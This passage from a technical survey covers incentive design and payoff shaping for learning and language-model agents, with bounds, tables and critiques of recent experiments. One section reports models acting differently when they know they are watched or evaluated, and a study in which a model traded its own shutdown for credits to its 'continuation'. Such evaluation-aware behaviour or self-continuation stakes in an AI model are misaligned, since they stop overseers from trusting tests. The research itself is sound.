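- An agent with a spending limit of 0.5 can't offer more, however much it benefits.
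- If cooperation attracts payments, an agent that would have cooperated anyway has a reason to stop until somebody pays.
- A learning agent may not know its own utility. Zhang and colleagues' agents can start out as ignorant of their utilities as the designer is, and an agent that has only ever met defectors has no experience from which to value cooperation.

### Two cases of ignorance

How much it matters that the designer doesn't know the agents' utilities depends on the shared objective Φ. Some objectives, such as the quality of a service or the number of sites that robots watch, don't depend on those utilities. The designer can then measure Φ directly and knows which outcome it wants, so not knowing the utilities mainly raises the payments required.

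Suppose the designer wants both agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and knows only that neither can gain more than 3 by defecting. It can pay each slightly over 3, or about 6 in total, instead of the 2 it would pay if it knew their utilities. If it first learns each utility to within 0.05, it knows each gain to within 0.1, so a safe total payment is at most about 2.4. Learning is worthwhile only if the agents then play long enough for the designer to recover its cost. Zhang and colleagues' steering guarantee belongs to this case, because their designer starts with its own utility for every outcome.

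If Φ is welfare, the designer doesn't know the target. More observation helps it steer the agents but doesn't show which outcome to aim for, and a larger budget only helps it enforce the outcome it has chosen, even if that outcome is wrong. It needs a different kind of evidence, about how agents affect each other. In road traffic, for example, it could measure the delay that one vehicle causes others and put a value on their time. It may not need an exact figure. In the message example, it only has to know whether the recipient gains more from a message than the sender loses by sending it.

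### How accurate the estimates must be

When the designer knows Φ, it can work out how much error it can tolerate. Let $\hat u_i$ now stand for its estimate of agent i's utility, and suppose the estimate is correct to within δ, up to a nonstrategic term:

$$|\,u_i(a) - \hat u_i(a) - h_i(a_{-i})\,| \le \delta.$$

The designer uses the shaping term $\Phi - \hat u_i$, plus anything that depends only on the others' actions. (A large enough addition of this kind keeps all the payments non-negative.) Apart from nonstrategic terms, each agent's shaped payoff $v_i$ is then within δ of Φ. At an equilibrium $a$ of the shaped game, any switch by agent i to another action $b_i$ satisfies

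$$\Phi(b_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a) \;\le\; v_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - v_i(a) + 2\delta \;\le\; 2\delta.$$

The first step allows for an error of δ at each of the two outcomes, and the second holds because no agent gains by switching away from an equilibrium. So a change of action by one agent can raise Φ by at most 2δ.

If Φ is the number of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, every switch to cooperation raises it by 1, so estimates with δ below 1/2 rule out any equilibrium with a defector. Utilities inferred from behaviour are good enough for this purpose because the bound doesn't depend on the nonstrategic terms that behaviour can't reveal.

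The designer can also give Φ a weight α by using $\alpha\Phi - \hat u_i$, which lowers the bound to 2δ/α. A designer who knows nothing about the utilities can set every estimate to zero. If no agent can change its utility by more than B, these estimates are correct to within B/2, and the formula gives the earlier bound of B/α. Better estimates therefore let the designer reach the same bound with a smaller weight.

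### Agents that know someone is watching

An estimate is useful only if the agents later act on the same utilities as they did during the learning phase. An agent that knows it is being watched may behave differently, and the designer then learns the utilities that fit its behaviour under observation. If the estimates are within δ of those utilities, but the agent's utilities shift by up to 0.3 when nobody is watching, the bound on Φ grows from 2δ to 2δ + 0.6. Each of the learning methods above makes it easier for an agent to behave differently when watched, because it marks the learning phase with its own signals or contexts. No-regret learners don't exploit this, but an agent that plans ahead could.

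Even a company that trains its own agents and writes their rewards may not know their utilities, because many different goals can score well in training and may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that didn't maximise each instance's own chance of completing its task. A designer who assumed that every instance cared only about its own success would not have predicted this. The gap between an agent's written reward and the utility it acts on is part of δ, so designers also need to test agents they trained themselves.

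### Tests that separate motives

Perrault and Wilder ask why AI agents cooperate. An agent may care about another agent's success for its own sake, or it may cooperate as a means to its own goals, for example because it expects a favour in return. Either motive can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. An agent that cares about its copies should keep helping them when their rewards conflict with its own, while an agent that helps them only because they share its goals should stop. They propose four ways to tell the motives apart:

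| What the researcher changes | Informative result | What it suggests | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether future partners will learn of the agent's choice | Behaviour changes | The agent cooperates partly as a means to its own goals | The change doesn't affect how much the agent cares about the other |
| The type of reward, from credits to something with little further use | The agent gives some of it up for the other | It cares about the other | The reward really has little further use |
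| The description of the other agent, in a way that leaves its usefulness the same | Behaviour changes | It cares more about some agents than others | The agent considers both descriptions equally useful |
| The description of the other agent, in a way that changes its usefulness | Behaviour stays the same | It doesn't cooperate as a means to its own goals | A change in how much it cares doesn't exactly cancel the effect |

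The opposite result is inconclusive in the last two tests. Each test could fail if its assumption is wrong, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several.

The tests took place in a simulated world where each language model pays 10 credits per round for its computing and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between packages of tasks and credits for itself and another model. In one case, it must choose between getting the single credit it needs to survive and giving the other model 100 credits. The types of task that each model tended to choose served as a reward with little further use.

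OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually agreed to its own shutdown in exchange for 10,000 extra credits for a "continuation" of itself, but almost never for a "fork". Apart from that word, the descriptions were identical, including the statement that the other model had the same context. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that the model cares about agents it considers close to itself. They acknowledge that the line between self and other is unclear for AI agents. The model might instead regard its continuation as itself, in which case it isn't showing concern for another agent.

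When the researchers said that future partners would see its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous with credits and preferred tasks, but no more willing to shut down. Under the same condition, GLM 5.3 gave more to models it considered unlike itself. Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous to nearly every other model, and publicity made little difference. A designer who observed only public choices would therefore overestimate how generous GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 are in private.

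In a third version, the models were told that they were in an evaluation that would run many times, and that success would be measured by the average number of credits a model earned. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then cooperated much less, and Claude Fable 5.1 started to favour its own continuation and fork over other models. Because this version both announced an evaluation and set a goal, it can't show which of the two changed the behaviour.

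Perrault and Wilder also counted how often the models' reasoning or stated rationale mentioned that the situation might be a test or a simulation:

| Model | Standard version | Choices are public | Told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the evaluation in only 4 of 400 responses across all versions. These figures are minimums for how often models suspected a test, because even models told about the evaluation often didn't mention it. A model's reasoning is therefore not a dependable guide to whether it suspects a test. It isn't a dependable guide to motives either, because in several comparisons GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour changed while the summaries of its reasoning gave little or no sign of why.

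It is also unclear what counts as a payment to a language model. The credits were fictional, and the models may have pursued them only to play the role the prompt described. Perrault and Wilder suggest training models to want a made-up currency instead, but nobody yet knows which approach better predicts behaviour in other settings. They present their results mainly as a demonstration of method and warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour. Utilities inferred under one prompt may therefore have a large δ under another.

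## Experiments with learning agents and language models

For every experiment on payoff shaping, it matters whether whoever set the incentives knew the agents' utilities and whether anyone checked that the outcome was an equilibrium.

In 2018, Tobias Baumann and two colleagues had a planning agent give rewards and punishments to learning agents playing simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The planner chose these by predicting how they would change the players' next learning step, which requires knowing or estimating the players' payoffs. Players that would otherwise have learned to defect learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after the planner stopped intervening, but in others the rewards and punishments had to continue.

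### A network that designs payments

Baumann's planner had to learn from scratch for each game. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train one neural network that takes a description of any game in a class and outputs payments for it. A second network, trained beforehand and then frozen, predicts how agents will play the game with those payments. The researchers backpropagate the error through the second network to adjust the first.

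The second network predicts a correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted source draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. In the coarse version, an agent must decide whether to obey before it sees the recommendation. A game usually has many of these equilibria, so the network predicts the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Small changes in payoffs then usually change the predicted play only slightly, as the training method requires, whereas Nash equilibria can suddenly appear or vanish.

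In one task, a principal pays two agents according to a result it can observe, without seeing what either agent did. Thoma and colleagues' example is a father who can see whether the Christmas tree is up but not which of his children helped. In another task, two agents each send a job to one of several machines, and the designer taxes their choices so that the last machine finishes sooner. The researchers measured the results twice, first with the prediction network and then with an exact solver:

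| Task | Type of equilibrium | Average improvement, predicted | Average improvement, exact | Games made no worse, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 52% |
| Contracts | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Machine scheduling | Correlated | 0.34 | 0.10 | 57% |
| Machine scheduling | Coarse correlated | 0.21 | 0.05 | 84% |

The improvements are much smaller under the exact solver, probably because the first network learned to exploit errors in the second network's predictions. In almost half the games in the top row, the contracts left the principal worse off than paying nothing would have. A separate search of up to 400 trial adjustments per game raised the average gain in that row from 0.05 to 0.29, so there were much better contracts close to the ones the network produced.

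In Thoma and colleagues' experiments, the designer knows all the payoffs. The solver calculates its own approximate equilibrium of each changed game rather than confirming the network's predictions, so only the exact figures are a reliable guide to equilibrium play. No agents played these games. If real agents settled on a different equilibrium from the solver's, the payments could work better or worse than the table shows.

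### Incentives that learners give each other

Payments that work for one set of payoffs can fail when the payoffs change. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player gains 1 by defecting, a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating is enough. If all the original payoffs double, defecting gains the player 2 and the same bonus is too small. Instead of using fixed amounts, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, base incentives on differences between the agents' rewards, which grow and shrink with the payoffs.

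In DRIVE, an agent that does at least as well as it expected announces its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the announced one. The announcer adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. Suppose one agent always defects and earns 3 each round, while the other always cooperates and earns 0. The defector announces 3, and the cooperator replies with −3. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 3, so the two have swapped payoffs.

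After this swap, cooperation is dominant: against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 0, and against a defector, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. But the swap is exact only if one agent keeps exploiting the other. After a long run of mutual cooperation, the victim's average payoff is still close to 2, so an agent that defects once earns about 2 in that round, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

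Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and on three versions of two richer games. In Coin, an agent earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. In Harvest, 12 agents pick apples, which stop growing back if the agents pick them all. When rewards were stable, an older method in which agents exchange fixed tokens worth 1 did about as well as DRIVE, and slightly better in Harvest.

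The researchers changed the rewards during training, increasing them fivefold in one test and shrinking them to about 2% of their original size in another. With the fixed tokens, cooperation fell significantly in nearly every case. DRIVE maintained cooperation, apart from brief dips in a test where the rewards repeatedly came close to zero.

DRIVE needs no central designer and no advance knowledge of the agents' utilities, but it relies on every agent to report its rewards honestly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalise agents that did nothing wrong. Their proof that DRIVE is unaffected by changing rewards assumes that everyone's rewards are scaled by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so it doesn't cover a case in which one robot's sensor wears out. They show that cooperation is dominant in the two-agent prisoner's dilemma only, and they don't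 prove that learning converges. In the larger games, they measured how much the agents cooperated but not whether an agent could have gained by deviating.

A device that schedules a household's appliances may not be able to ask the neighbours anything. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, design a bonus for this case that needs only the household's own costs, total demand and the price of electricity. In their simplest model, two households each run an appliance at the time they both prefer or at another time. With the inconvenience parameter set to 0.5, their costs are:

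| | Preferred time | Other time |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred time | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 |
| Other time | 1.5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Using the preferred time is each household's dominant strategy, so both use it and pay 1. If they took turns, each would pay 0.75 on average. When they play repeatedly, taking turns is an equilibrium if they value tomorrow more than half as much as today. But both using the preferred time every day is also an equilibrium.

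Taking turns can also be barely worthwhile for the household that gives way first. If each household values tomorrow's costs at 0.51 of today's, the first to give way pays a discounted average of 0.99 instead of 1, while the other pays only 0.51. Perera and colleagues simulated two populations in which cheaper strategies spread. With this discount factor, most runs ended with everyone using the preferred time.

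Perera and colleagues add a bonus to a device's training reward when the device has passed up its lowest-cost option and both its own costs and everyone else's are below average. The simulated populations then learned to take turns even at a discount factor of 0.51. The simplified game has the same pure equilibria with and without the bonus, so the bonus changed only which one the populations reached. There is no proof that the bonus preserves the equilibria of every game, as there is for potential-based shaping.

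When only one population has the bonus, both populations pay less than if neither had it. But at low discount factors, the population without the bonus benefits more, because the one with it is more likely to give way first. A household therefore has little reason to buy such a device itself, and would do better if its neighbour bought one.

The device's maker needs to know its customer's costs but not the neighbours'. Perera and colleagues worked out the equilibria only for strategies that remember just the other household's last move. In their fuller simulation with several appliances and learning agents, they tracked costs but didn't test for an equilibrium.

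### Rewards written by a language model

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) use a language model to invent bonuses like this one. Their agents are two simulated cooks in the game Overcooked, who share 20 points for every soup they deliver and get nothing for the steps leading up to a delivery. The model writes four reward programs, and the researchers train new agents on each. The researchers then give the model the results, and it writes four more programs.

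The researchers choose the best program by the number of points the agents score in the game itself. This guards against programs that reward useless activity, such as picking up ingredients and putting them down again. Average points per episode were:

| Kitchen | Game points only | Best of first four programs | Best of second four programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
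| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The paper reports a nearly 12-fold rise in deliveries for Coordination Ring, but its table shows an increase from 0.15 to 7.65, which is 51-fold. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, since a score of 13 at 20 points per soup means 0.65 deliveries. That would make the 12-fold figure correct.

The comparison favours the written programs because it compares the best of several candidates with the plain game score. It doesn't include a hand-written bonus or potential-based shaping. The margins of error measure variation between episodes, not between training runs, so they don't show how reliably the method would find a good program again.

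Both cooks want the same thing, so these experiments involve no conflict of interest. The designer writes the agents' rewards and so knows them. Urgun and Gungor also measured how strongly the two cooks' actions depended on each other, but they don't claim that this measure or their other diagnostics show an equilibrium.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) automates more of the design. One language model writes the program that controls a group of agents, and a second model rewrites the first model's instructions and tools. In the game Cleanup, ten agents eat apples that grow only while the river is clean. An agent loses 1 point when it cleans the river, but everyone benefits.

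The second model's changes depended on the shared objective. When Gallego asked it to raise the score of the worst-off agent, it added an explicit fairness mechanism in every run, usually a cleaning rota. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the program writer, the lowest score rose from below −80 to 290. Total output was about 1% lower than when the objective was output alone.

One program controls all ten agents, so none can skip its turn at cleaning. Gallego therefore describes the result as joint optimisation, not as an equilibrium among self-interested agents. If the agents had separate owners, an owner might gain by leaving the cleaning to the other nine agents.

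### Four mechanisms for language models

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues study language models that have conflicting interests and choose their own actions. They test six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompt each model to maximise its own total points.

The models play four games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in earlier sections. In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the agent that named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each has an incentive to undercut the other. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the public goods game, three agents can each put 1 into a pot, which grows by half before they divide it equally.

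Two of the four mechanisms use the agents' histories. Under repetition, the same agents play again with probability 0.8 after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents get new partners each round and see their partners' records. The fuller version of the record also shows how each partner's earlier partners behaved.

The third mechanism is a mediator, a third party that can act for any agent that delegates its decision. The mediator publishes its plan in advance, and the plan can depend on who delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it can promise to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent's payoffs are then:

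| Own choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to this mediator is never worse than either of the other actions, and it is strictly better than both if the other agent also delegates. The mediator needs the agents' trust and the ability to act on their behalf, but it doesn't need money or the power to forbid anything.

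The fourth mechanism is a contract of the kind described earlier, which takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In CoopEval, the models write the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves. Each model proposes one, the models vote, and they play under the winning proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues put all the payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The averages over the four games are:

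| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Some mechanisms have wide margins of error (0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation), so the ranking of those two is uncertain.

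Selection here is calculated from the models' results against each other, and the models themselves do not learn. The calculation starts with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of models that earn more than average. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models become less common and the average payoff falls. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that fail to cooperate become less common instead. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at first but the second-lowest by the end.

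Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, which is possible because contracts can transfer payoffs between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

They also prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms. If some outcome is better for all agents than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the agents the payoffs of the better outcome. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller record. The agents follow the better plan and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates from the plan. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms,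 so the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the models will reach.

The researchers checked whether the mediators and contracts that the models proposed made cooperation an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant. These checks concern the rules that the models wrote and don't establish that the models' actual play was an equilibrium.

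None of these mechanisms is potential shaping. Repetition, reputation and mediation don't change the original game's payoffs. Contracts do, and the contract discussed earlier, in which a defector pays the other agent 2, makes welfare an exact potential of the prisoner's dilemma. But contracts in CoopEval don't need to have this property, and no designer chooses a shared objective.

### Models that do not play the equilibrium

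GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the one-shot games, while the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o sometimes identified an action as dominant but still randomised, giving unpredictability as its reason. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to hunt stag. Contracts didn't solve this problem for GPT-4o or Qwen3-30B, but the other mechanisms did.

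The results for reputation are also hard to reconcile with equilibrium play. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated more when the chance of another round was lower, even though a good reputation is worth less in that case. The simpler record led to slightly more cooperation than the fuller one, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly.

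Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report the opposite result, with agents cooperating more than equilibrium predicts. They used Gemini Pro in two games. One is the output game between two firms described earlier, with larger numbers. In the other, agents bid for shares of a resource, such as network capacity, and each agent pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it.

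In the output game, each firm produces 5 at the Nash equilibrium and earns 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1. The two agents started at 5, and in the second round one cut its output to 4. The other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. When the researchers made one firm raise its output to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first firm cut back. The agents cooperated less near the end of the game, and in the last round an agent played its best response.

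In a repeated game with a known last round and only one equilibrium per round, equilibrium reasoning predicts no cooperation. Both agents will be selfish in the last round whatever happened earlier, so cooperating in the round before it can't earn cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. CoopEval avoids this problem by ending repeated games at random, so cooperation can be an equilibrium.

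The prompts also differ. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents converged to the Nash equilibrium, consistent with the defection Tewolde and colleagues saw in one-shot games. When the prompt asked only for the highest total payoff over several rounds, the agents changed their actions very slowly, and the results depended on where they started. When the agents were not told the number of rounds, their play was unstable.

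The cooperative prompt for the resource game gave the agent much more guidance. It explained that everyone would gain by lowering their bids together, suggested a low bid as a signal, and told the agent to match low bids and punish high ones. The results for this game therefore show that Gemini Pro can carry out a cooperative strategy, but they don't show that it would come up with one. The paper doesn't print the corresponding prompt for the output game, so it is unclear how much help those agents had.

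Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they saw each other's individual actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, although an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. When the agents valued the good very differently, they switched abruptly to selfish best responses.

Yao and colleagues explain this behaviour with a formula in which each agent increases

$$u_i + \theta_i \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j - \frac{\gamma_i}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}(a_i - a_j)^2.$$

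Here $\hat u_j$ is the agent's estimate of another agent's payoff, $\theta_i$ is the weight it puts on that payoff, and $\gamma_i$ sets its penalty for acting differently from the others. If the estimates are right and $\gamma_i$ is zero, the agent has the same incentives as one with the shaped payoff $u_i + \alpha W$, where $\alpha = \theta_i/(1 - \theta_i)$. The agent that cut its output to 4 had a fitted $\theta_i$ of 0.4, which corresponds to $\alpha = 2/3$.

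The formula describes the results but is weak evidence for any explanation of them. In each round of the two-firm game, the researchers observe one action per agent and can adjust two weights to fit it, so the formula could fit many different actions. They also let the weights change from round to round, using rules derived partly from the models' own accounts of their reasoning, which may be incomplete.

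### Guarantees without equilibrium play

A guarantee about shaped payoffs can survive small departures from equilibrium. Suppose that no agent could raise its shaped payoff by more than η by switching actions alone. The earlier argument for the bound B/α then gives

$$\Phi(b_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a) \;\le\; \frac{B + \eta}{\alpha},$$

where B is the most that an agent can change its own utility by switching. In the prisoner's dilemma, B is 1, so the bound rules out defection once α exceeds 1 + η. If agents are willing to forgo up to 1, the designer needs a weight above 2 instead of 1.

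Raising α helps only if η doesn't grow with the payoffs. If an agent always gives up a fixed amount, that amount matters less as α rises. But an agent that chooses at random a tenth of the time gives up more as the stakes rise, so a larger α may never bring the bound close to zero. No experiment described here measured η for language models at different stakes.

Departures from equilibrium that help the agents can harm the designer. In the resource game, each of two agents values the whole resource at 2 and bids 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half the resource each, and their payoffs rise from 0.5 to 0.9, but the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. Yao and colleagues count this as higher social welfare because they add up only the bidders' payoffs. If the seller's revenue is included, the total does not change, because the lower bids only move money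 from the seller to the bidders.

A designer who used the equilibrium to predict revenue would therefore be badly wrong, even though the agents cooperated. The designer could also waste money paying for cooperation that would have happened anyway. Learning the agents' utilities from a one-round test wouldn't prevent either mistake, since Gemini Pro played the Nash equilibrium under a one-round prompt but cooperated under a different prompt.

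CoopEval also suggests that proving a good equilibrium exists is a weak basis for choosing a mechanism. Reputation with the fuller record and contracts can both support cooperation in equilibrium, but the models' average payoff was 0.23 with reputation and 0.80 with contracts. Many of the contracts made cooperation dominant, so agents didn't have to predict what the others would do. This may help explain why contracts worked best. But GPT-4o's random choices show that even dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation.

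None of these experiments directly tests potential shaping on language-model agents. The compute-market simulation described earlier doesn't either, because its bots follow simple rules. A basic test could add αW to the models' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and see whether they start cooperating when α exceeds 1. A second test, in the stag hunt, could compare adding αW, which leaves the hare equilibrium in place, with promising 3.01 to anyone who hunts stag alone, which removes that equilibrium. Repeating both tests with different prompts, numbers of rounds and payoff scales would show whether the predicted thresholds hold beyond a single set-up.
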